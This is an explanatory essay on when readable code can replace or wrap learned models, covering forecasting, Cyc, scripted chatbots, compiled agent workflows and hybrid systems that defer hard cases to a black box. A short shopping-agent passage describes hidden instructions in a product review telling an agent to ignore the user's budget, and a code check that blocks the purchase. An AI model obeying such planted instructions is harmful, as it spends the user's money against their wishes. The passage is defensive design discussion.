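The neural network AlphaFold predicts protein shapes far better than any readable program, and no short formula predicts them. Learned models also lead in medium-range weather forecasting. But readable programs can do nearly as well as learned models at predicting quantities with regular patterns, even if nobody knows the law behind those patterns.

Aygün and colleagues measured such a gap on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 28 datasets from seven fields. They had ERA write one general forecasting program using only basic software libraries. It adds up a starting level, a trend, a seasonal pattern, the effects of dates and holidays, and a correction for recent errors. These are the errors relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season's values, from May 2025:

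| Forecaster | Relative error |
|---|---|
| ERA, a separate program for each dataset | 0.671 |
| Best neural network on the leaderboard | 0.679 |
| ERA, one general program | 0.734 |
| Auto-ARIMA, a standard statistical method | 0.964 |
| Repeating the last season | 1.000 |

The general program's error was about 8% higher than the best network's, and it achieved 83% of the network's improvement over the simple forecast. Newer networks may have widened the gap. The separate programs beat the network, but many rely on boosted trees, which makes those programs harder to inspect.

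The general program's long-range forecasts are also easier to check. One of its settings shrinks the trend by 10% at each step. If admissions are rising by 10 a week, the trend can add 10, then 9, then 8.1 and so on, but never more than 100 in total. A hospital can decide in advance whether that limit is sensible for an epidemic.

Large AI models may not write readable scientific models unless someone requires it. For example, when Google researchers used ERA to estimate carbon dioxide levels from weather-satellite data, the resulting model was a neural network.

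Another option is to keep the known equations and use a large model only for the part that has no known law. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), language models estimated how much contact people would have each week, and an ordinary epidemic model used those estimates to calculate hospital admissions. In tests from 13 starting weeks in autumn 2020, a period that included a second national lockdown, the combined system forecast more accurately than the same epidemic model with contact held at its latest level, especially further ahead. The system is partly transparent, since officials can check how contact leads to admissions but not why the language model predicts that people will stay at home. The contact estimates may also have drawn on training data about the lockdown, although they were least accurate when the language models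 had no information about upcoming policy changes.

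## Why open-ended language, dialogue and agentic work resist compression

A language model can guess how people will respond to a lockdown because it learned from text about people in a huge variety of situations. Researchers have spent decades trying to write such everyday knowledge down as rules, with little success. Chatbots need this knowledge for almost every reply, and so do AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Large models have greatly reduced the work of writing rules, but the amount of work may not have been the main obstacle.

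### The long tail

A few words are very common and a vast number are rare. By Zipf's law, a rough regularity in most languages, a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank. Suppose a language has a million words that follow the law exactly, and a program needs a separate rule for each:

| Rules, commonest words first | Share of the words in a text that the rules cover |
|---|---|
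| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds only 16 percentage points to the share of words covered. A program that replies to people also has to handle whole sentences. If words occurred independently, a program with 100,000 rules would cover every word in only about one in six ten-word sentences.

Open-ended tasks also depend on a long tail of facts that are rarely written down. Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. A program that helps people share things out needs this distinction, but hardly any book mentions it.

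However, one general rule can cover many rare cases. Adding "-ed" gives the past tense of thousands of verbs, including some that don't exist yet. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a larger example. Lenat's system had to represent the fact that no moose is a mouse, and the same for roughly a hundred million other pairs of kinds of living things. His team covered them all with one rule, which assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. The long tail is therefore a problem only where rare cases don't follow from general rules.

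### What scaling laws imply

Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors shrink as developers make it larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. With unlimited training data, it becomes

L(N) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34

N is the number of parameters. L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that came next. A loss of 1.69 would remain however large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable.

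| Parameters | Loss | Loss that a larger model could remove | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.46 | 0.77 | 9% |
| 1 billion | 2.04 | 0.35 | 13% |
| 10 billion | 1.85 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 100 billion | 1.76 | 0.07 | 17% |

Halving the removable loss takes almost eight times as many parameters. The formula has no point at which a network has learned the rules of language and stops improving. One possible explanation is that networks learn common patterns first and then ever rarer ones.

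A program might still be smaller than the network. A few lines of code can calculate the first million digits of π, whereas a network might need millions of parameters to memorise them. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, so nobody can rule out a short program for English, though it might be impossible to read. Scaling laws are good evidence that neural networks have very many patterns to learn from text, but weak evidence about how briefly a program could express them.

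### Cyc

The largest attempt to write down common sense by hand was Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984. His team looked for sentences that readers understand only because of what they already know. In "A man leads a horse into a barn while its head is wet", for instance, "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced by "roof". The team wrote in formal logic that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalised these statements as far as they could, for example to "animals have heads", and added any exceptions.

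In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. Liu reports in *Cyc* that the project eventually took 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that the system ever achieved general intelligence. Its known commercial uses relied on fairly standard methods for expert systems and for combining databases.

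Hand-written knowledge did better on a limited subject. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* describes a 2002 pilot in which Lenat's company and two other teams encoded 70 pages of chemistry. Their systems did about as well as people on exam questions about those pages, but the encoding cost $10,000 a page.

Large models would remove most of that cost. Cyc cost about $7 per rule. If a model used 100 tokens for each rule, at $10 per million tokens, it could write 30 million rules for $30,000. But Lenat and Marcus report that larger Cyc teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent. Thousands of copies of a model writing rules in parallel could have the same problem.

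Cyc also had to draw conclusions from its rules quickly. Its general-purpose reasoning program ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Coding models could write more of these, so slow reasoning may also be partly a labour problem.

Checking the result would still be difficult. At ten seconds per rule, reading 30 million rules would take about 83,000 hours. Readers would still have to check what the rules imply together, and Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning. Cyc's 30 million hand-written rules weren't enough. Billions of machine-written rules might be, but people could hardly inspect them.

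### Scripts for conversation

Scripted chatbots ran into the long tail as well. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a therapist with rules roughly like this one:

```
"I am X"  ->  "How long have you been X?"
```

The rule gives a sensible reply to "I am unhappy", but it answers "I am the person who rang yesterday" with "How long have you been the person who rang yesterday?" A programmer can add an exception for that sentence, but users will keep finding others that need one. A later chatbot, A.L.I.C.E., had about 40,000 patterns and won the award for best program three times at the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike conversation. Neither it nor any other program ever won the contest's higher award for passing as human.

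Conversations also branch, so if a user can make ten kinds of remark at each turn, six turns give a million possible conversations. Designers of booking systems avoid this by keeping only the facts the program needs, such as the origin, destination and date of a journey. With three facts, each either known or missing, the program has only eight situations to handle, whatever order the conversation takes.

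This works because the program can safely forget everything else the traveller said. But someone deciding whether to leave a job might mention a sick parent in passing, and 20 turns later the parent's illness could be the main reason to stay. A designer can't list in advance which facts such a conversation will need. Large models could easily write millions of scripted replies, but a program built from those replies would still need a way to decide what to remember.

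### No finished specification

A large model that writes and revises a program needs a score to show whether each revision helped. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) separates steps that are correct if they run exactly as specified, such as loops, from steps like summarising, where the instructions don't determine a single correct output. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) find that specification remains a fundamental problem even for business workflows.

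Suppose a tenant asks for help writing an email to their landlord about a damp wall. A firm email might get the wall repaired, or it might sour a friendly relationship. The best tone depends on the tenant's history with the landlord and how much the tenant wants to stay, which the tenant may not have mentioned. A test could check that the email is polite and mentions the damp, but many bad emails would pass.

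Developers can sometimes use a score in place of a specification, as in games built around tasks that seem open-ended, such as bargaining. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), an agent improved its own workflows for bargaining and persuasion games. Early on, a language model judged about one in eleven actions, and it agreed with the code in all but one case. These figures exclude messages, which are the part of the games most like ordinary conversation. The agent then moved the language model's decisions into code too, and code came to make nearly all the final decisions.

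Developers could also score a readable program on how well it predicts the next word, since any text supplies the right answers. They trained large models this way without specifying what a good sentence is, so the lack of a specification isn't an absolute barrier. But once the program has rules for the common patterns, each further rule will improve its predictions only slightly, so this approach still faces the problem of the long tail. A program that predicts text well also won't necessarily write what the tenant needs.

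### How long it would take to read

Segerie and Gédéon, who proposed having large models write whole AI systems in plain code, guessed that a person's knowledge might fit into 100 million lines. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, 30 hours a week, for 50 weeks a year:

100,000,000 lines ÷ 200 lines per hour = 500,000 hours ≈ 333 years

A large company could hire 333 reviewers and finish reading the program in a year. But each would have read only 0.3% of it, and many faults come from how distant parts interact. The 10 million concepts assumed in the estimate make about 50 trillion pairs. The program would also keep changing. If large models rewrote 1% of it each week, reading the changes would take 167 full-time reviewers.

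At the same speed, one person can read 6,000 lines in a week. Reading Poesia and Sampaio's longest chess programs would take that person more than eight weeks, and the programs still performed much worse than a neural network.

The 100 million figure is only a guess. Lenat thought Cyc would need 100 million assertions to reason like a person, according to a David Auerbach article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, but the match between the two numbers is probably a coincidence. Even if the guess is a hundred times too high, one reviewer would need more than three years to read the program.

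### Workflows that agents repeat

Much agentic work is less open-ended than conversation, and fixed code can handle a surprising amount of it. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use simulated websites such as a shop and a forum. For each task, annotators decided whether someone who knew only the request and the site's functions could write the whole program in advance.

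They classified 81% of the tasks as needing no language model while the program ran. The other 19% needed one for a step such as judging whether a review is negative. The model's answer could fill in a value or choose between branches already in the program, but couldn't add new actions. None of the tasks needed a new plan partway through.

These figures assume that each site offers programs a complete set of functions. The functions the forum actually offers support only 33% of its tasks. *Doing Less with More* (2026) makes the general point that fixed methods work only where someone has already implemented the operation. The share of tasks that can run without a language model also depends on how much reading they involve. On the encyclopedia site, only 2 of 23 tasks could.

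Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent that works this way, after writing the missing website functions by hand. For each request, a large model writes a Python program before seeing any of the site's content. These are the results on 581 WebArena tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Writes the program first | 77.8% |
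| Chooses one step at a time, with the same website functions | 66.7% |
| Chooses one step at a time, using only a browser | 55.1% |

Fixing the program in advance made the agent more successful but slower. However, the researchers left out tasks with vague instructions and tasks whose results they couldn't score, which are the hardest kinds to specify. The large model also writes a new program for every request, so full inspection would require someone to read a program each time, which might take longer than doing the task.

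A program is more worth reading if it will be reused many times. Trooskens and colleagues had a large model write code for 400 tasks that each required calling the right function with the right values. The code worked for 96% of them without further calls to a model. On scanned invoices, text patterns alone extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0% when the fixed program called a large model to read the invoices. Invoices from hundreds of suppliers put the same facts in different places and words, so even this routine office job involves many uncommon cases.

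Reusable programs can also be built from records of what agents have already done. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, tried this on two recurring tasks. For requesting money through a payment app, their system reduced 34 calls recorded over three runs to 11. They then rebuilt the workflow from two runs at a time and tested it on the third. With some help from hand-written code, it passed 15 of 21 checks in total. All six failures came from one run, in which the recipient wasn't in the app's friend list. Neither of the other two runs included this case, so the workflow stopped without sending a request.

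The system refused to produce a program for the other task, which was to apply a list of songs to a playlist. The records didn't show whether the agent had added the songs or removed them. A large model could have guessed, and its code would have looked clear. El Yadouni and Li don't report how many of the benchmark's 56 recurring tasks their system could turn into programs.

The best evidence from real use comes from Microsoft's cloud network, where an agent system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) reports that after eight months, fixed code handled about 45% of runs. Another 30% used fixed steps with some calls to a language model, and an agent directed the remaining 25%. Before a procedure could become fixed code, it needed at least 50 successful runs in the mixed form, had to pass other tests, and had to have its logic reviewed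 by a person.

These shares count runs, so a few very common types of incident could account for much of the 45%. Fixed code may be able to handle a much smaller share of incident types. The results also come from one organisation, without a controlled comparison. Even so, they show that a company can turn a large part of an agent's repetitive work into code that people can read.

### Writing a skill as weights

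A large model can't necessarily write down how it does a task. The 2026 experiments in which models wrote the weights of small neural networks are a useful test, because a network doesn't have to consist of readable rules. If models could write good networks for tasks with no known procedure, they might be able to pass on skills they can't state as code.

So far, the successful networks written by large models have been programs in another form. Goworek and colleagues studied one that GPT-6 Astra wrote to play Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Without running the network, two large models translated it into Python that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Models could write good programs for such games about a generation before they could write good networks.

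Recognising handwritten digits has no such simple procedure, and Astra's poor results on it fit this pattern. Training a network of the same design on 60,000 images gave 97% accuracy, almost twice Astra's average. This comparison puts Astra at a disadvantage, because it had to write its networks without seeing the images. The researchers also tried only one task of this kind. People also struggle to turn such skills into procedures, since most can recognise a 9 at a glance but couldn't write rules that cover everyone's handwriting.

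### The fixed parts of an agent

Developers can still make the code around an agent readable, even if they can't replace the agent. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), ordinary code sets the order of the steps and the tools available, and a language model reasons only within particular steps. A permission check can be simpler still. This illustrative one limits a shopping agent:

```
def may_buy(item, spent):
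    return item.seller in APPROVED and spent + item.price <= 200
```

Suppose a review of $2,000 headphones contains hidden instructions to ignore the user's budget. The language model might follow them, but the check would block the purchase. A reader can be sure of this without understanding the model, as long as the price comes from the shop's records and the agent has no other way to pay. The check won't stop a fake review from steering the agent to a poor pair for $150.

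*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) indicates how much such checks would have to cover. Across 40 agent systems, 48% of the language models' outputs affected what the program did next or ran as code. Of these, 40% were free text, and the systems' checks on which outputs to accept were often weak. If a model has to choose from a list of permitted actions, code can reject any answer that isn't on the list. Free text is harder to check. A readable rule can stop an agent from emailing strangers, for example, but can't reliably detect a secret in an email to a colleague if it's phrased in words nobody thought to search for.

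## Systems that decide clear cases and defer the rest

A program that can't recognise every leaked secret can still approve emails that plainly contain none, such as automatic calendar replies, and defer the rest to a person or a large model. Fixed code and an agent divide the incidents on Microsoft's cloud network in a similar way. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable arrangement for moderation, in which smaller, faster models do most of the checking and large models handle grey areas such as sarcasm. If readable rules did the initial checks, people could inspect the logic behind most decisions. By contrast, xList-Hate, the hate-speech checklist, needs a language model for every post.

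### The error of the whole system

Coverage, c, is the share of cases that the program decides itself. The fallback is the person or model that decides the others. The error of the whole system is

total error = c × (program's error on kept cases) + (1 − c) × (fallback's error on deferred cases)

If the program decides 80% of cases and gets 1% of them wrong, and the fallback gets 8% of the deferred cases wrong, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%.

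It is easy to put the wrong number into this formula. Suppose tests show that a large model gets 3% of all cases wrong. The program defers the cases it finds hard, and the model may find them hard too, so its error on them could be well above 3%:

| Model's error on deferred cases | Model's error on the cases the program keeps | Total error with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 8% | 1.75% | 2.4% |
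| 12% | 0.75% | 3.2% |
| 15% | 0% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the company would make fewer mistakes by using the large model for everything. The model decides the deferred cases either way, so adding the program changes the total error by c × (program's error on kept cases − model's error on the same cases). The combined system is therefore more accurate than the model alone only if the program makes fewer errors than the model on the cases it keeps. Otherwise, the company gives up some accuracy in exchange for lower cost and readable decisions.

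Kovács and colleagues tested RuleChef on 200 bank queries. Its rules labelled 125 of them and got 3 wrong, while a large model prompted for every query got 4 of the 200 wrong. A system that used the rules where they matched and the model for the other 75 queries would make between 3 and 7 mistakes, depending on how many of the model's 4 mistakes were among those 75.

### When to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should defer a decision. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of d. If the program's most likely answer has a probability p of being right, deciding has an average loss of 1 − p, so the program should defer when 1 − p is greater than d. For a site that loses $5 from a wrong decision and pays $0.50 for a review, d is 0.1, and the program should defer whenever p is below 90%.

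That version assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer has probability q of getting the case wrong, the program should defer only when 1 − p is greater than d + q. The penalty for deferring also includes delay, so a car's braking monitor can't pass a hard case to a person.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the program is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90%. Analysts can check this by grouping held-out cases by reported probability and measuring accuracy in each group. If the program is right only 80% of the time when it reports 90%, it is deciding cases it should defer. Analysts can correct the probabilities with a curve fitted to the observed accuracy, but a program that is calibrated overall may still be overconfident about some kinds of cases, for example posts in Portuguese.

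A generalized additive model (GAM) can output a probability directly, which a simple rule set can't do. Each rule's accuracy on held-out data can serve as a substitute. Another option is to have several programs vote and defer when the vote is close, so that a 15–1 vote stands and a 9–7 vote goes to the fallback. But programs written by the same large model may share a mistake and so agree on the wrong answer.

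### How much a readable model can keep

Researchers call a readable model with a black-box fallback a hybrid interpretable model. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, combined short rule sets and linear models with large ensembles of trees. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, extended CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's short list for predicting arrests, so that the user can set a minimum coverage. Both teams increased coverage and watched for a loss of accuracy:

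| Experiment | Prediction | Coverage before accuracy clearly fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin | Income, from census data | About 50% |
| Wang and Lin | Juvenile delinquency | About 80% |
| Wang and Lin | Accepting a coupon; being frisked by police | None, since accuracy fell steadily |
| Ferry and colleagues | Income; employment | About 70% |

On the juvenile data, two rules decided 80% of cases, and the whole system was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the black box alone. On the COMPAS arrest data, Ferry and colleagues found that a hybrid could be more accurate than the black box alone. This one keeps 43% of the cases:

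```
IF no prior crimes AND age 30 or over               -> won't reoffend
ELSE IF more than 5 prior crimes AND age 24-30      -> will reoffend
ELSE IF 1-3 prior crimes AND age 30 or over         -> won't reoffend
ELSE                                                -> ask the random forest
```

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of small decision trees. Each tree either decides a case or passes it to the next, and the last tree can pass it to a black box. Training minimizes the number of errors plus a penalty, η, for each deferred case. Suppose 100 training cases reach the same leaf of a tree. Giving them all the best single answer would get 15 wrong, while the black box would get 6 wrong. If η is 0.05, deferring all 100 adds a penalty of 5 to the 6 errors. The total of 11 is less than 15, so the leaf defers. If η is 0.10,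 the total is 16, so the leaf decides.

These are some of the accuracies when the trees could defer at most 25% of cases to XGBoost, the boosted-tree method:

| Dataset | One tree, no deferral | Trees with deferral | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |

Deferral barely improved results on the loan dataset, where a single tree was already close to XGBoost, as Rudin's argument from noise would predict. It closed most of the gap on the other two datasets. Across all 25 datasets, deferring about 40% of cases was enough to come within 2 percentage points of XGBoost.

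Heile and colleagues also found that the black box's error on deferred cases can be more than ten times the tree's error on the cases it keeps, partly because of overfitting. If the black box has memorised some training cases, its error on them is misleadingly low, so the training method learns to defer similar cases, and the black box then gets many of the new ones wrong. Their method reduces this problem by also training the black box on cases close to the deferred ones.

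### PAJAMA

All of these experiments used tables. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, tried deferral on a harder job, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Their system, PAJAMA, works like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 short Python programs for a dataset. Each prompt includes ten example pairs and one of ten criteria, such as relevance, readability or use of evidence.
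2. Each program scores the two answers separately. If the scores are too close, the program abstains.
3. Software tests the programs on up to 500 labelled pairs, discards those that do worse than guessing and keeps the best 8 to 21.
4. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. It then combines their votes into a probability that the first answer is better.
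5. If that probability is close to 50%, a language model decides.

As an example of the weighting, suppose one program is right 75% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first program picks answer A and the other two pick B. The first program's choice puts the odds in favour of A at 3 to 1, and each choice of B divides those odds by 1.5. The result is 1.33 to 1, or a 57% chance that A is better, so a cautious system would defer.

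Without any fallback, the programs chose the right answer in 78.1% of about 17,600 pairs, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87.7% for GPT-4.1. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, scored 79.7%, but the programs were 47 times as fast. Unlike ExecJudges, which needs new programs for every search topic, PAJAMA uses the same programs for a whole dataset.

The accuracy figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4, whose preference counts as the correct answer for 10,000 of the pairs. On the two test sets labelled entirely by people, the programs scored 72.2% against GPT-5 Thinking's 68.4% on one, and 70.4% against its 82.6% on the other. The data also exclude ties and pairs that annotators strongly disagreed about, so ordinary data would contain more hard cases.

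This is how accuracy changed as the programs deferred more pairs to various language models:

| Fallback | 32% deferred | 42% deferred | 81% deferred | Language model decides all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 80.0% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.2% | 81.3% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 82.0% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.8% | 84.8% | 86.9% | 87.7% |

With OLMo-2 7B as the fallback, deferring 32% of pairs was 5.0 points more accurate than using the language model alone, and 2.9 times as fast. It was also about 2 points more accurate than using the programs alone. By the formula above, the programs beat the language model by about 7 points on the pairs they kept, and the language model beat the programs by about 6 points on the deferred pairs.

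With Qwen2.5 14B, there was no gain in accuracy. Even when the programs decided only their highest-confidence 19% of pairs, the system was 0.8 points less accurate than the language model alone. This implies that the programs were about 4 points less accurate than the model on those pairs. Deferring 42% of pairs still made the system more than twice as fast as the model alone, but 2.9 points less accurate.

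Huang and colleagues didn't use GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or any newer proprietary model as the fallback. Such models would probably also do better alone. Better coding models might narrow the gap by writing better programs, since on one dataset programs by the older GPT-4o scored 82.2% and programs by Opus scored 88.8%.

PAJAMA can also label data for training a reward model, a network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Writing the 80 programs cost about $7, while having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs cost $364. On a standard benchmark, a reward model trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8%, and one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52.2%. Neither model is much use, since guessing would score about 50%.

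An earlier version of PAJAMA had mostly the opposite result. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) used 52 programs written by GPT-4o. The reward model trained on the programs' labels did much worse on ordinary chat (75% against 92%) and reasoning (60% against 82%). It did better only on hard chat questions, by 2 points.

### What inspection leaves out

Ferry and colleagues suggest that developers might certify a hybrid model for the cases its rules cover, while experts regularly check the black box's decisions on the rest. Whether that makes the system safe depends on whether the dangerous cases go to the rules or to the black box.

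One of Wang and Lin's models for the census data has two rules, which together decide 72% of cases. Both predict an income below $50,000, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. A moderation system could easily end up the same way, because harmless posts are often easier to recognise than harmful ones. Suppose a site gets 10,000 posts a day, 100 of which contain threats. Readable rules publish 8,000 posts and pass the other 2,000, including 90 of the threats, to a large opaque model. People can then read the logic behind 80% of all decisions, but only 10% of the decisions about threats.

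The other 10 threats go straight onto the site. The rules treated them as clear cases, so neither the large model nor a moderator sees them unless a user complains. PAJAMA could make similar mistakes. One of its criteria rewards names, dates, numbers and citations, but the programs can't check whether these are accurate. When researchers added fake or irrelevant references to one of two equally good answers, 20% of PAJAMA's verdicts changed. An answer full of invented sources might win nearly every vote and so never reach the fallback.

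People can edit the programs, though edits don't always help. Claude Code revised them to ignore fake references and decorative formatting. After the revision, fake references changed 17% of verdicts, and formatting changed 14%, down from 23%. But the decorated answers won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

Deferral can also leave some groups with far fewer decisions from the readable rules than others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, trained thousands of hybrids on three datasets and compared coverage by age, gender and race. In several cases the gap in coverage between two groups approached 100 percentage points. With one method on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants were generally less likely than others to get a decision from the rules.

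Sometimes a reader can see this in the rules. In the COMPAS list above, all three readable rules require an age of at least 24, so the random forest decides the case of every younger defendant, and the rules don't help a defence lawyer with a 19-year-old client.

The gaps in coverage between groups were usually largest when the rules decided between 25% and 75% of cases. Higher coverage leaves less room for a gap. If two groups are the same size, their coverage can differ by at most 10 points when overall coverage is 95%, but by up to 100 points when it is 50%. Jabbar Zare and colleagues greatly reduced the gaps, with little effect on accuracy, by rejecting any rule list whose coverage differed by more than 5 points between groups in the training data. But this didn't make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. Many people still got a readable decision from one hybrid and a black-box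 decision from another hybrid that was about as accurate.

### Audits and alarms

To find confident mistakes, somebody has to check a random sample of the cases the program decides itself. On the site with 10,000 posts, 1 in 800 of the posts the rules publish contains a threat, so a moderator who reads 100 of them a day will find a threat about once every eight days. The site could also run a large model on a bigger random sample and have moderators read whatever it flags. That would find more threats for the same amount of reading, but the moderators should still read some posts the model didn't flag, because the model and the rules may miss the same threats.

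Coverage needs monitoring too, because it can change without anyone editing the program. Heile et al. and Ferry et al. both found that coverage on held-out cases was close to coverage in training, but they had split each dataset at random, so the held-out cases came from the same conditions as the training cases. When Huang et al. moved PAJAMA's programs to different datasets, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average and 6.9 at worst, even though they reset the thresholds and chose the programs again each time. A site that hadn't noticed a change in its posts wouldn't make these adjustments.

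The site can easily set an alarm on coverage, the share of posts that the rules decide. If the rules normally decide 80% of 10,000 posts a day, chance alone would move that figure by about 0.4 points from day to day, so a fall to 77% almost certainly means something has changed. Real posts arrive in bursts, for instance during a football match, so the site would have to set the alarm's threshold from its own records. It should also track each rule and each group of users separately, since a rise in one can hide a fall in another. The alarm won't go off if spammers replace harmless posts with harmful ones that match the same rules, so the site still needs the random audits.

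The site should also decide in advance what to do when coverage falls. A drop from 80% to 60% doubles the number of deferred posts, from 2,000 to 4,000 a day. If people review these posts, either reviewers will have half as long for each one or a backlog will build up. Lowering the confidence threshold would clear the backlog, but the program would then decide cases it used to defer, at a time when its old test results have become less reliable.
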